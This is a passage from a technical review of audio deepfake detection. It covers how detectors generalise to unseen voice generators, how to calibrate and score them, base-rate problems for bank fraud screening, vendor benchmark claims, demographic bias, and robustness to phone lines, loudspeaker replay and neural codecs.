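The method probably understates how hard the collections are, though. The paper describes a plain 80/20 split of each collection into training and test sets, and doesn't mention keeping speakers or source files apart. All the fakes in In-the-Wild come from 219 files, so pieces of the same file probably ended up in both sets. A detector could then do well by recognising the file.

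Hong and colleagues avoid this weakness because they tested on speakers who were missing from the training data. The EER of 0.83% suggests that the three cloning systems they trained on, which are more recent than most of In-the-Wild, were still easy to detect once a detector had trained on their speech. It is an open question whether this is also true of the very newest systems. If a detector misses a generator it has never trained on, that result alone doesn't show whether the speech is harder to detect or only unfamiliar.

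#### Traces of particular generators

In the sound-effects experiment, changing only the generator caused most of the failure, which is good evidence that detectors learn generator traces. *Diffusion Reconstruction towards Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from speech. They encoded and decoded training clips with a neural codec, which leaves the words and voice almost unchanged but adds the codec's traces, and trained the detector to classify the copies as fake.

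Training the detector with the codec Encodec lowered its EER on Encodec fakes from 25% to 7%. Results on fakes from other codecs were mixed, and on one type the EER rose from 51% to 55%. Training with another codec, DAC, lowered the EER on DAC fakes from 43% to 28% but raised it above 65% on two other types. The detector had evidently learned to recognise each codec rather than synthetic speech in general.

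#### Accidents of the data

The best-known accidental clue is the length of the silence at the start of clips in ASVspoof 2019. According to Müller and colleagues (2024), this length alone separates real clips from fake ones almost perfectly. The clue also works on the contest's test set, so the problem did not show up in the contest scores.

Silence can't fully explain the failures, because in the same study the EER on In-the-Wild still rose by at least 30 points even with silence removed from the start and end of every clip. Other features of the recordings also matter. The 2021 phone audio used the same generators as the 2019 contest, yet sending it over phone systems raised the EER by 11 to 21 points, depending on the detector.

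In the sound-effects test, by contrast, a new source of real recordings did almost no harm to detection. This may be because Li and colleagues trained on five sources, while all the genuine speech in ASVspoof 2019 came from one. A detector trained on recordings from only one studio can treat that studio's sound as a sign of real speech, and training on five different sources makes this less likely.

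Unfamiliar generators and unfamiliar recordings both cause failures, and which causes more depends on the training data. Hardness seems to be the smallest of the three causes, at least for generators up to about 2024.

### Remedies and what they gain

The table summarises the measured gains. The rows come from different tests, so they show whether each remedy works but not how the remedies rank.

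| Remedy | Tested on | EER without | EER with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained speech model | In-the-Wild, after training on ASVspoof 2019 | 34% at best | 11% to 18%, but over 30% in one study |
| More varied training data | Eight unfamiliar collections, average | 13.9% | 2.9% |
| Reconstructed training samples | Five collections, average | 15.8% | 12.2%, or 8.2% with other changes |
| Adaptation to unlabelled recordings | FakeOrReal, after training on ASVspoof 2019 | 48.1% | 37.4% |

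Pretrained models make a detector less dependent on the quirks of one collection, but the size of the gain varies a lot between laboratories. Wang and colleagues trained a detector of this type on ASVspoof 2019 data and measured an EER of 10.7% on In-the-Wild, while Cheng and colleagues measured 17.9%. In the "harder or different" study, the EER rose by 30 points, so it must have been over 30%. A tester who adopts a published design should therefore measure its error again rather than rely on the paper's figure.

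More varied training data has produced the largest gains. In *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection*, Huang, Mao and Qian (2025) held the total amount of data constant and found that a detector trained on eight sources of speech beat one trained on a single source. Training on 16 generators with 2,500 clips each also beat training on fewer generators with more clips each. Adding sources mainly improved the separation between real and fake scores, while adding generators mainly improved accuracy at a fixed threshold.

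They then combined twelve existing datasets and drew more evenly from each combination of source and generator, so that the large datasets didn't dominate the small ones. With balancing, 200 hours of data gave a lower average error than all 6,400 hours without it. Even the best version, which used the whole pool with balanced sampling, had an EER of 13.9% on one Chinese collection.

Reconstructed samples are easier to make than new fakes because they only require passing existing recordings through another model. The choice of model mattered in tests by Cheng and colleagues, where a diffusion-based codec lowered the average EER from 15.8% to 12.2%, but HiFi-GAN raised it to 20.9% and DAC to 21.9%. Further changes to the detector and its training brought the average down to 8.2%. A detector taught that genuine speech becomes fake once it has passed through a neural codec could also flag ordinary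 callers if phone or messaging services start to use neural codecs.

**Adaptation** uses unlabelled recordings from the setting where the detector will be used. Thani, Singh and Singh (2026), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Audio Deepfake Detection with Modular Statistical Transformations*, describe each clip with numbers from wav2vec 2.0, then adjust the training clips' numbers so that they vary together in the same way as the new recordings' numbers. This and some other processing raised accuracy on FakeOrReal from 52% to 63%. Most of the gap remained, since the same method reached 95% to 96% when trained and tested on the same collection. The baseline was also weak. The wav2vec-based detector that Wang and colleagues trained on the same contest's data had an EER of 11.9% on FakeOrReal without adaptation, compared with 37.4% in this paper.

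### Is the gap closing?

There is a good case that it is. In 2022 the best detector had an EER of 34% on In-the-Wild. The largest model that Huang and colleagues trained in 2025, on a bigger pool of 12,000 hours, had an EER of 0.8% there. It averaged 1.65% over eight public collections, none of which it had trained on, and did better than a larger detector that another team had trained on 74,000 hours. Model size also helped once the data was varied enough. When Huang and colleagues roughly tripled their model's size, its average error fell by almost a quarter, which weakens the earlier doubts about bigger models.

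They also tested detection on 5,000 clips from each of nine commercial speech services, half in English and half in Chinese. The same model caught 96% of the clips on average, and more than 99% of those from Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, Baidu and iFlytek.

The first evidence against this view comes from the same nine services. The other team's detector caught over 99% of the clips from Google but only 40% of those from the Qwen3 service. Huang and colleagues' largest model did better on the Qwen3 clips but still missed 13% of them. It also caught fewer ElevenLabs clips than their smaller model did, 86% against 92%. The test contained no genuine speech, so it doesn't show how many real callers either detector would have flagged.

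The low errors on public collections are also partly due to the collections' age. Most of them contain generators that are several years old, and training pools have since filled up with speech from the same or similar systems. In addition, so many researchers now report results on In-the-Wild that they can choose designs that happen to do well on it, even if nobody trains on it directly.

Detectors have become much better at catching generators that resemble something in a large and varied training pool, and they also do better than before when a new one first appears. But a generator that works differently can still reopen the gap in error between known and new generators, as neural codecs seem to have done. Codecfake gave some of the worst results for every training set that Wang and colleagues tried, and Cheng and colleagues' best method still had an EER of 20% on codec fakes. The error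 on a new voice model matters far more to someone about to release it than the average error over old ones.

### A procedure for holding out generators

Suppose a company is preparing to release a voice model that generates codec tokens. It wants to know how well detectors will identify the model's speech as synthetic, and it has speech from ten generators, including the new model.

| Generators | How they produce speech | Use |
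|---|---|---|
| YourTTS, XTTS | Text to speech with a HiFi-GAN-type vocoder | Training, with one family left out at a time |
| DiffVC, RVC | Voice conversion | Training, with one family left out at a time |
| Qwen3-TTS, CosyVoice 2, the company's previous model | Codec tokens | Training, with one family left out at a time |
| MaryTTS | Joined recordings | Locked away |
| F5-TTS | Flow matching, which turns random noise into a spectrogram in small steps | Locked away |
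| The new model | Codec tokens | Final test only |

The team first trains the detector on all three training families, holding back some clips for testing. It then trains the detector three more times, each time leaving out a different family and testing on it. Leaving out single generators isn't enough, because XTTS clips, for example, may resemble the YourTTS clips a detector has trained on.

Suppose the EER on the codec-token family is 3% when that family is in the training data and 19% when it isn't. The 16-point gap is how much the error rises because the family is unfamiliar, which Müller and colleagues call "difference." If the EER were 15% even with the family in the training data, more data of that kind wouldn't be enough and the team would need a better detector.

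Families can overlap. In the fifth ASVspoof contest, YourTTS, XTTS and DiffVC all used HiFi-GAN or a vocoder derived from it, so the team should add a round that holds out the first two families in the table together.

#### Splitting by recording source and language

The genuine speech needs the same treatment. The team could collect it from audiobooks, broadcast interviews and phone calls, and clone speakers from all three sources with every generator. Otherwise a detector can use the source to tell genuine speech from cloned speech. All clips of one speaker, and all pieces of one original recording, should stay on the same side of the split.

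The team can then copy the design of the sound-effects study, testing with a new source, a new family, and both together. If errors rise mainly with the new source, the team needs more kinds of genuine speech, and if they rise with the new family, it needs more kinds of generator.

Evaluators can hold out languages in a similar way. *RADAR Challenge 2026* (Luong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 33 teams developed detectors on English speech and then tested them on more than 100,000 clips in several languages. Each language needs both genuine and synthetic speech, or the detector may learn to label all speech in a language such as Italian as fake.

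One result suggests that language may be a smaller obstacle than the generator. Hong and colleagues trained a detector only on Mandarin, and it had EERs of 3.5% and 4.6% on the two English collections from ASVspoof 2021. They credit the multilingual pretraining of XLS-R. But the four contest teams had EERs several times higher on the same collections, even though they had trained on English and also used pretrained models. Another laboratory should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the result.

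#### The locked set and the final test

Someone outside the detector team should produce the MaryTTS and F5-TTS clips and keep them. The team runs the detector on them once, after it has fixed the design and the threshold. If the team changes the detector after seeing the result, those clips have become development data and it needs new ones.

The team tests the new model last, using two detectors, one trained on speech from the company's previous model and one trained without it. If the EER is 4% with the previous model and 20% without it (again invented numbers), detectors trained on the old version will mostly recognise the new one, but those trained on neither version won't. The company could help by giving detector developers samples before the release.

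Many companies will download a detector rather than train one. They can't choose its training data, but they can look up what the data contained and mark each of the ten generators as included in it, related to a generator that was included, or new. If the developer hasn't published the training data's contents, the company can't claim that any released generator is new to the detector. The company's own unreleased model may be the only one it can be sure is new.

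#### When new generators appear

Each time an important new generator comes out, the team should test the current detector on its speech and record the error rate before adding any of that speech to the training data. After a year or two, these error rates will show whether this detector's gap between known and new generators is closing, which old collections can't show.

After each update, the team also has to retest the detector on old generators, because retraining can make it worse on them. When Li and colleagues retrained AASIST on sound effects alone, its EER on speech rose to 33.6%. Mixing speech into the new training data brought it back down to 3.6%.

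## Scoring a detector: thresholds, calibration and rare events

The held-out tests in the last section all use the equal error rate (EER) as their measure. Setting the EER threshold requires knowing which recordings are fake, which a bank doesn't know in advance.

In *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, Zhou and Wang (2026) tested what happens when a detector's threshold is carried over to new data. They used a published detector that combines XLS-R with AASIST and was trained on data from the 2019 ASVspoof contest. Its EER on part of that contest's test set was 0.21%, and they kept the threshold that gave this result. On In-the-Wild, the collection of celebrity clips, the EER was 11.2%, which understates the failure at the original threshold, where the detector rejected 78.7% of the genuine clips and accepted only 0.3% of the fakes. The detector still ranked most genuine clips above most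 fakes, but most of the genuine clips now scored below that threshold.

### A cost for each kind of mistake

For the fifth ASVspoof contest, Wang and colleagues replaced the EER as the main measure with a detection cost function:

cost = β × (false rejection rate) + (false acceptance rate)

The weight β depends on how much harm each mistake does and how common spoofed speech is:

β = (cost of a false rejection × share of genuine speech) ÷ (cost of a false acceptance × share of spoofed speech)

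The organisers assumed that accepting a spoofed clip is ten times as harmful as rejecting a genuine one, and that 5% of speech is spoofed. This gives β = (1 × 0.95) ÷ (10 × 0.05) = 1.90. False rejections get the larger weight because there are 19 genuine clips for every spoofed one, which outweighs the tenfold difference in harm.

T27, one of the leading entries, had an EER of 3.3% on clips from the fifth contest and 17.3% on clips from the 2019 contest. The cost is 1.90 × 0.033 + 0.033, or about 0.10, when both error rates are 3.3%, and about 0.50 when both are 17.3%. A system that accepts everything has no false rejections and a false acceptance rate of 100%, so its cost is exactly 1, and any detector with a higher cost is worse than having none. Zhou and Wang's detector had a cost of about 1.50 on In-the-Wild.

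A detector's minimum detection cost is calculated at the best threshold for the test, which can only be found using the correct labels. Its actual detection cost is calculated at a threshold fixed beforehand. If the minimum is low and the actual cost is high, the detector separates genuine and spoofed speech well but its threshold is poorly set.

### T45 and T27

The contest sets its threshold in advance, which works only if each score is a log-likelihood ratio, a measure of the strength of the evidence. In *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026), a score of log 3 means that the evidence favours one answer by three to one, and a score of 0 means that it favours neither. With β at 1.90, the threshold is −log 1.90, or −0.64, so the system should accept a clip unless the evidence favours spoofing by more than 1.9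 to one.

These are the results of the top three entries in the open condition. The last column is explained below.

| Entry | EER | Minimum cost | Actual cost | Log-likelihood-ratio cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T45 | 2.6% | 0.075 | 1.000 | 0.79 |
| T36 | 3.4% | 0.094 | 1.000 | 0.89 |
| T27 | 3.4% | 0.094 | 0.138 | 0.19 |

T45 won because it separated genuine from spoofed speech best. But its scores ran from 0 to 1, so every clip scored above the threshold of −0.64 and the system accepted them all. Wang and colleagues varied the assumed share of spoofed speech from 0.1% to 99.9%, which moves the threshold. At many of these thresholds, T45 accepted everything or rejected everything. T27, whose team had calibrated its scores, had lower detection costs across the same range.

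The contest ranked entries by minimum cost and only encouraged teams to calibrate, so T45's team had little reason to do it. Of all 34 entries in the open condition, 15 had an actual cost of 1 or more. T27 would have won if the contest had ranked entries by actual cost.

#### The correction

If a score *y* between 0 and 1 is a probability, the formula log(*y* / (1 − *y*)) turns it into something close to a log-likelihood ratio. A score of 0.5 becomes 0, and 0.9 becomes 2.2. Wang and colleagues applied this to T45, and its costs fell sharply, nearly to the best that any calibration could achieve. The formula keeps the scores in the same order, so the EER and the minimum cost don't change.

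The formula fails if the scores only look like probabilities. T27's team used a more general method, logistic regression, which uses labelled clips to determine how far to stretch and shift the scores. *WeDefense* (2026), a paper on an open-source detection toolkit, describes doing this with the fifth contest's development set. On the evaluation set, which contains different attacks, the actual cost of the better detector fell from 0.42 to 0.22. On the development set it was only 0.05. Most of that difference comes from the detector separating real and fake clips less well on the evaluation set, which calibration can't fix. Its EER was 1.2% on the development set and 8.1% on the evaluation set, and an 8.1% rate of both misses and false alarms gives a cost of 0.23.

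The labelled clips also have to resemble the speech the detector will be used on. Zhou and Wang tried seven ways to avoid this requirement by using unlabelled recordings to correct the scores. The most successful one treated the top quarter of scores as genuine and the bottom quarter as spoofed, then adjusted the scores to fit. On In-the-Wild it cut false rejections from 78.7% to 47.3%. On a sample of the 2021 deepfake data, where 96% of the clips were spoofed, most of the top quarter was spoofed too, and the corrected detector accepted everything. Nearly all of a bank's calls are genuine, so there the bottom quarter would consist mostly of genuine calls that the method treated as spoofed.

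A bank therefore needs its own labelled recordings. It could use past calls from customers whose identity it has confirmed, and play clones from several generators over the same kind of phone line. It should calibrate the detector on one part of these recordings and measure the actual cost on another part that has different speakers and generators.

#### Scoring all thresholds at once

The actual cost describes a single threshold, while the log-likelihood-ratio cost averages over the full range of thresholds, according to *QBFF* (2026). Each clip adds a penalty, measured in bits, and confident mistakes add the most. A score that favours the right answer by nine to one adds 0.15 bits, and one that favours the wrong answer by nine to one adds 3.3 bits. The genuine and spoofed classes have equal weight in the average, however many clips each contains.

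A detector that always reports "no evidence either way" has a log-likelihood-ratio cost of 1, so a value above 1 means that a detector's scores, taken at face value, are worse than no information. AASIST, one of the contest's baseline detectors, had an EER of 29%, which is better than chance, but its log-likelihood-ratio cost was 4.0. Anyone who took its scores as strength of evidence would have done better to ignore them.

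#### Alongside speaker verification

A bank that also uses speaker verification can make a third mistake, which is to accept a different person who simply claims to be the customer. For this case the organisers used:

cost = 1.58 × (customers rejected) + 0.16 × (other people accepted) + 0.84 × (spoofed speech accepted)

Each term in brackets is an error rate. The organisers gave a small weight to accepting another person because they assumed that such attempts make up just under 1% of the total, compared with 5% for spoofing. Their verification system had a minimum cost of 0.69 without a working detector, and the best entry's was 0.08. Scores from the verification system and the spoofing detector need a common scale before a bank combines them, so *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025) adds a calibration step for each.

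### One clone in 10,000 calls

The contest's assumed spoofing rate of 5% is probably far too high for a bank's phone line. Suppose a bank receives 1,000,000 calls, 100 of which use a voice clone, and its detector misses 3.3% of clones and wrongly flags 3.3% of genuine calls. The detector would catch about 97 clones but also flag about 33,000 genuine calls, so only about one alarm in 340 would be correct.

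With both errors at 17.3%, the detector catches 83 clones and flags about 173,000 genuine calls, and one alarm in roughly 2,100 is right.

The same problem affects any search for something rare. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020), which describes a contest for detecting fake videos, suggests that fewer than one video in a million may be fake in realistic conditions. At that rate, even an extremely accurate detector would raise more false alarms than correct ones.

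Whether catching 97 clones is worth 33,000 false alarms depends on what the callers want to do. If each false alarm costs the bank $5 in staff time, catching one clone costs about $1,700. That is worth paying to protect a transfer of millions, but not a balance inquiry.

The table shows two ways to improve the odds. In one, the bank runs a second check on every flagged call and acts only if that check also flags it. The second check has the same error rates as the first, and its errors are independent of the first check's. In the other, the bank runs the detector only on the 10,000 riskiest calls, such as requests to send a large sum to a new account. These calls include half of the 100 clones.

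| Calls checked | Each error rate | Clones caught | Genuine calls flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 | 3.3% | 97 of 100 | 33,000 | 0.3% |
| All 1,000,000 | 17.3% | 83 of 100 | 173,000 | 0.05% |
| All, with a second check | 3.3% | 94 of 100 | 1,100 | 8% |
| All, with a second check | 17.3% | 68 of 100 | 29,900 | 0.2% |
| The riskiest 10,000 | 3.3% | 48 of 50 | 330 | 13% |
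| The riskiest 10,000 | 17.3% | 41 of 50 | 1,700 | 2% |

With both measures and errors of 3.3%, the bank would catch 47 of the 50 clones and flag 11 genuine callers, so about 81% of the calls it flagged would be clones. The 50 clones in the other calls would go unchecked, which is acceptable only if those callers can't do much damage.

The weak assumption here is that the detectors' errors are independent. Two detectors built on the same pretrained model will often be wrong about the same call, for instance because the line is bad. Calling the customer back on a number the bank already has is a better second check, because it doesn't depend on the sound of the voice.

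The bank can also set a stricter threshold and accept that it will miss more clones. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) argues for reporting how many fakes a detector catches at a fixed, low false alarm rate, and uses 1%. At that rate, the million calls would still produce 10,000 false alarms. If the bank can handle only 100, it needs a false alarm rate of 0.01%. By the 3/*n* rule, a tester would need about 30,000 genuine calls with no false alarms to show that a detector meets that rate. Few speech test sets contain that many genuine phone recordings.

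### Reading accuracy claims

Accuracy is the share of all clips that a detector labels correctly, so it depends on how many of the clips are clones. On the million calls, a program that labels every call genuine is 99.99% accurate but detects no clones. Conversely, 79% of the images in *VendorBench-100* (2026), a test of image detectors, were fake, so a program that always answered "fake" would have been 79% accurate.

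A useful accuracy claim includes the test data, the generators, the threshold, both error rates and the share of clones. *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark*, published in May 2026 by Podonos, a company that evaluates voice AI, notes that vendors' accuracy figures are mostly around 99%, but that each vendor chose its own test set and threshold. Podonos built a shared test and kept the labels private.

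The best result so far is 99.93%, which two detectors from Neural Defend achieved in October. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026), in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, give nearly everything a reader needs to judge it:

| What a claim should state | Neural Defend's result |
|---|---|
| Test data | 4,524 English clips, 4.8 seconds long on average; genuine speech from three public collections |
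| Generators | About 25, including ElevenLabs, F5-TTS and Chatterbox; no full list |
| Threshold | The detector's default, fixed in advance |
| Both error rates | False rejection 0.1%, false acceptance 0.0% |
| Share of clones | Half |

Each detector made three mistakes in the whole test. The field is improving fast, as the number of systems above 95% rose from two in May to 13 in October.

A bank still couldn't expect 99.93% on its own calls. The genuine clips come from collections such as VCTK, which also supplied the genuine speech for earlier ASVspoof contests, so developers may have trained on the same speakers. Neural Defend ran its detectors itself and sent Podonos the answers. Podonos made phone-quality versions of the clips but had published no results for them by the end of October.

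The number of genuine clips also limits how precisely the false rejection rate can be estimated. Two or three false rejections among 2,262 genuine clips are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%. In the million calls, which include 100 clones, a rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 false alarms and 0.4% would mean 4,000.

A ranking by accuracy can also put the wrong detector first. In the May release, Resemble AI was 98.05% accurate, with a false rejection rate of 2.5% and a false acceptance rate of 1.4%. Aurigin AI was 96.75% accurate, with rates of 1.5% and 5.0%. On the million calls, Aurigin's detector would raise about 15,000 false alarms and miss five clones, while Resemble's would raise 25,000 and miss one or two. A bank with few staff to check alarms might well prefer Aurigin's.

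On another leaderboard, DFBench, Resemble AI's detector has a false rejection rate of 5.6% on genuine speech, more than double its rate on Podonos's test. The two leaderboards may have tested different versions, but a buyer who saw only one would have a poor idea of how many genuine customers the detector would flag. Resemble AI also makes Chatterbox, one of the generators in Podonos's test, and has used Podonos's services to evaluate it, so its detector may have been exposed to some of the test's speech before.

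Nine of the 11 free detectors with downloadable weights on the leaderboard scored between 48% and 63%, little better than guessing. Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (June release) reports that one of them reached 50% by calling every clip fake. Another free detector, NII AntiDeepfake, rejected 0.4% of genuine clips and accepted 58.6% of clones. Its default threshold may be too lenient, which calibration could fix, but readers can't tell from the leaderboard because Podonos doesn't publish EERs. Evaluators should publish the minimum cost or the EER as well as the errors at a fixed threshold.

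Independent tests of detectors for other media have found large gaps between claims and results. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) covers commercial tools for images and video. Several companies claimed accuracy above 98%, but four tools were below 65%. Workado advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. Independent testing on general-purpose content found 53% accuracy, according to the National Law Review. The FTC says Workado's model had learned to classify only academic writing. The FTC's final order bars the company from making claims about its detectors without "competent and reliable evidence".

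None of the voice tests above used real calls to a bank or call centre. Podonos itself advises buyers to try detectors on a sample of their own traffic.

### Whose calls get flagged

Detectors reject genuine callers from some groups more often than others. In *FairSSD*, Yadav, Bhagtani and colleagues (2024) tested six detectors on about 900,000 genuine recordings by volunteers. The detectors had been trained on data from the 2019 contest, and their thresholds were set on the contest's data too. One was a wav2vec 2.0 and AASIST detector like the one Zhou and Wang tested. Its false rejection rate was about 52 percentage points higher for South Asian women in their twenties than for Canadian women of the same age. Among men, the gap between South Asian and Australian speakers was 33 points.

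The six detectors also flagged speakers with a stutter more often, on average, than fluent speakers. The stuttered speech came from a separate collection, so differences in recording may explain part of that gap.

The EER can hide such gaps. Among American speakers in their sixties, the same detector's false rejection rate was 11.4 percentage points higher for men than for women, while the EERs differed by only 1.2 points. This happens because each group's EER is calculated at that group's own ideal threshold, while a bank usually applies one threshold to everyone.

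The training data seems to be the main cause. *DeepFense* (2026) compares detectors trained on two collections. Those trained on data from the 2019 contest had higher EERs for women, while those trained on CodecFake, where about 81% of the clips have female voices, had higher EERs for men. With CodecFake, the EERs for the easiest and hardest of 23 languages were 25 to 31 points apart.

Some groups also get less protection. In *SCDF* (2025), detectors were worse at recognising synthetic speech in older people's voices. This matters more to a bank with many elderly customers, because a fraudster who clones one of their voices is more likely to get through.

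Resemble AI reports no such differences for its own detector. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) reports that, on 10,240 clips with speakers from 30 US states, accuracy differed by at most two percentage points between genders, age groups or regions. This is encouraging, but a comparison of American regions reveals little about South Asian accents. A two-point difference can also matter, because a group with a false rejection rate of 4.5% gets false alarms at almost twice the rate of a group with 2.5%.

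A tester should report the false rejection rate for each group at the threshold the bank will use. An average of 3.3% could mean 2% for nine tenths of callers and 15% for the rest. In the million calls, that tenth would account for 15,000 of the 33,000 false alarms. A more lenient threshold for them would reduce the false alarms but let through more clones of their voices. A better approach is to add their speech, both genuine and cloned, to the training and calibration data and then measure the gap again.

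## Testing speech as people receive it

Most clips in the tests so far reached the detector as clean files. A bank receives the same speech after a phone network has compressed it, often with office or traffic noise in the background, and a frightened parent hears it through a phone's small speaker. A red team should therefore test the detector on clips with the same compression and background noise as a real call, and play those clips to people.

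### What happens to a voice on the way

An ordinary phone line samples sound 8,000 times a second, so it can carry only frequencies below 4 kHz. People can still understand the speech, but the line removes much of the energy in sounds such as "s" and "f" and in some of the traces that detectors use. It then compresses the rest. GSM, an old mobile phone codec, uses 13,000 bits a second, about a twentieth of the data rate of the clean files in the 2021 ASVspoof contest.

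| Step | What it removes | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phone line | Everything above 4 kHz | Compression distortion, gaps where data is lost |
| Internet call or voice message | Fine detail, more of it at low data rates | Compression distortion, sometimes gaps |
| Posting a clip online | Fine detail | Distortion from one or more rounds of compression |
| Background noise | Clean silence and other quiet detail | Traffic, other voices, music |
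| Playing a clip through a loudspeaker | The lowest and highest frequencies | Room echo and noise |
| Neural codec or speech enhancement | Much of the original waveform, which a network rebuilds | Traces like those of a voice generator |

Each step can hide a generator's traces. It can also make a detector trained on studio recordings reject genuine speech.

### Phone lines and compression

*ASVspoof 2021* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the most careful test of phone lines. The organisers sent genuine and generated clips over internet calls with five codecs, and over the public phone network from a mobile phone in Spain. Every route carried the same mix of speakers and generators, so differences in error came from the route.

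The best detectors performed well, and the winner's equal error rate (EER) was 1.3%. Detection was easier with codecs that kept frequencies up to 8 kHz than with those that stopped at 4 kHz, and it was hardest over GSM and the public phone network. Distance hardly mattered, and detectors did about as well on calls from France to Singapore as on calls within a local network.

But for one voice conversion system that was already hard to detect, the median error cost among the ten best entries, where 1 means the detector is useless, rose from about 0.4 on clean audio to over 0.8 on the public phone network. So a tester can't just measure a generator on clean files and add a fixed allowance for the phone line.

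The low average also depended on preparation, since the detectors that Müller and colleagues tried did much worse on the same phone audio. Like those detectors, the contest entries had only clean speech to train on, but all five leading teams altered their training clips to imitate real conditions, and the winner ran its clips through phone codecs. This probably explains much of the difference, and it suggests that the effect of a phone line is one of the easier problems to fix if the developer anticipates it. However, the contest added no background noise.

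The kinds of compression used online also had a modest effect. In the contest's deepfake task, clips compressed twice in different formats were slightly harder to classify than clips compressed once as Ogg files, but easier than those compressed once as MP3 or M4A.

The high errors in that task came mainly from the genuine speech. The winner's EER was 15.6% overall. When Liu and colleagues kept all the fakes but used only genuine clips from the collection the teams had trained on, the EER fell to 0.55%. With only genuine clips from an unfamiliar 2018 collection, it was 23.4%. The detectors scored fakes from every source similarly, but scored unfamiliar genuine speech much lower than familiar genuine speech.

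Silence seems to be part of the reason. Liu and colleagues scored each clip only by its share of silence, and this crude score separated the familiar genuine clips from the fakes with an EER of about 10%. When they cut the silences out, the contest's leading detectors got noticeably worse. This matters for phone calls because mobile networks often stop transmitting during pauses and fill the gap with artificial noise.

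### Loudspeakers and real rooms

A fraudster can feed a cloned voice directly into a call or play it from a laptop next to the phone. Playing it aloud adds distortion from the loudspeaker and echo from the room. The spoofing detection contests have studied loudspeaker playback mostly with recordings of real people, and their main lesson is about simulation.

In 2019 the organisers simulated the replays in software, which let them vary the size of the room, the echo and the distances. They also hid a small set of real replays in the test, with 26 speakers in three real rooms, and left it out of the ranking. Nautsch and colleagues report both results for the five best combined entries and for a simple baseline detector:

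| Detector | EER on simulated replay | EER on real replay |
|---|---|---|
| T28 | 0.4% | 30.7% |
| T45 | 0.5% | 20.0% |
| T44 | 0.6% | 33.7% |
| T10 | 0.7% | 32.0% |
| T24 | 0.8% | 31.7% |
| Baseline | 11.0% | 12.7% |

The baseline made at least 14 times as many errors as any of the five on simulated replays, but fewer than any of them on real replays. T28's team had also entered a single detector, whose error rate was slightly higher than the combined entry's on the simulation (0.5%) but much lower in real rooms (19.7%), so the last bit of tuning may have hurt performance in real rooms.

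Nautsch and colleagues suspect that error rates jumped from under 1% to 20% or more because the simulation left out background noise. Results in quieter rooms were closer to the simulated ones. The set of real recordings was small, with 540 genuine clips and 2,160 replays, but that can't explain such a large jump.

The 2021 contest reversed the arrangement by ranking teams on real replays and hiding a simulated set. This time the simulated set was harder, even though the organisers had measured the echo and noise in the same rooms. Four of the ten best entries were practically useless on it. A simulated room can make a detector look much better or much worse than it is, so testing how a detector handles loudspeaker playback requires real loudspeakers.

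Even the 2021 recordings were not fully realistic, because the "genuine" speech was also played through a high-quality loudspeaker instead of spoken by a person. Liu and colleagues also note that the contest never combined its tasks by playing synthetic speech through a loudspeaker into a phone. A company that wants to test its own voice clones this way will have to make the recordings itself.

### When genuine speech passes through a neural network

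In the fifth ASVspoof contest, the organisers compressed some of the genuine and spoofed clips with Encodec, a neural codec. Wang and colleagues found that Encodec, alone or combined with MP3, caused more errors than any other form of compression, followed by codecs limited to phone frequencies. Among the better half of entries in the open condition, the median minimum cost was 0.26 with Encodec and below 0.2 with everything else. In the closed condition, the winner's cost with Encodec was 0.35 and the next best was 0.55.

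A neural codec and a cloner such as Qwen3-TTS both end with a decoder that builds sound from tokens. They differ only in whether the tokens came from a person talking or from a language model. A detector that has learned the traces of decoders will therefore flag real speech that has passed through a neural codec as well as cloned speech.

Speech enhancement causes a similar problem. Programs that clean up noisy calls increasingly use neural networks, and a network that fills in speech buried under noise generates a little of what the listener hears. Wang and colleagues say some contestants asked what should count as spoofed. The organisers defined it as speech made by text to speech or voice conversion, so genuine speech still counted as genuine after being processed with Encodec. They expect the definition will have to change.

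Fraud detection needs to establish whether the voice's owner spoke these words on this occasion. By that standard, a customer whose phone uses a neural codec is genuine, and so is one whose headset removes background noise. People who have lost their speech and talk through an authorised clone of their old voice are harder to classify, because the audio is synthetic but they are not impostors. A bank that rejects synthetic speech will lock them out unless it gives them another way to prove who they are.

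A tester can at least measure the problem by passing genuine and cloned clips through a neural codec and reporting the false rejection rate for the genuine ones. If that rate rises sharply, the detector is mostly detecting decoders.

### Recordings that circulated online

Another approach is to collect recordings as people received them. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) gathered 56.5 hours of audio in 42 languages that people had flagged as possibly fake during 2024. Most users of their checking service, TrueMedia.org, were journalists and fact-checkers. Many of the fakes in the collection were meant to be believed, unlike the openly labelled ones in In-the-Wild.

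The measure here is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake clip as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Free detector | AUC on the 2019 contest's data | AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024 | After training on part of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| RawNet2 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| P3 (with a pretrained speech model) | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 |

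The best commercial detector had an AUC of 0.93 and was 89% accurate. It missed 16% of the fakes, and the published figures imply that it flagged about 8% of the genuine clips as fake.

Even these figures may overstate how well the commercial detectors work. When the labelling team couldn't trace a recording to its source, they labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of forgery and at least two commercial detectors flagged it. An untraced fake that most of those detectors missed was therefore likely to be left out of the test. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they saw no other way to tell a clone from a skilled human impressionist.

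People tend to submit clips they can't judge themselves, which biases the collection in the other direction and probably makes it harder than a random sample of online audio. It is also weak evidence about phone fraud, since most of it came from social media.

After retraining, detectors were about 18% less accurate on clips with background music and 8% less accurate on clips with background noise. With music, they missed 26% more fakes. Adding music is common in fake videos and takes no skill, so a test set for online audio should include it.

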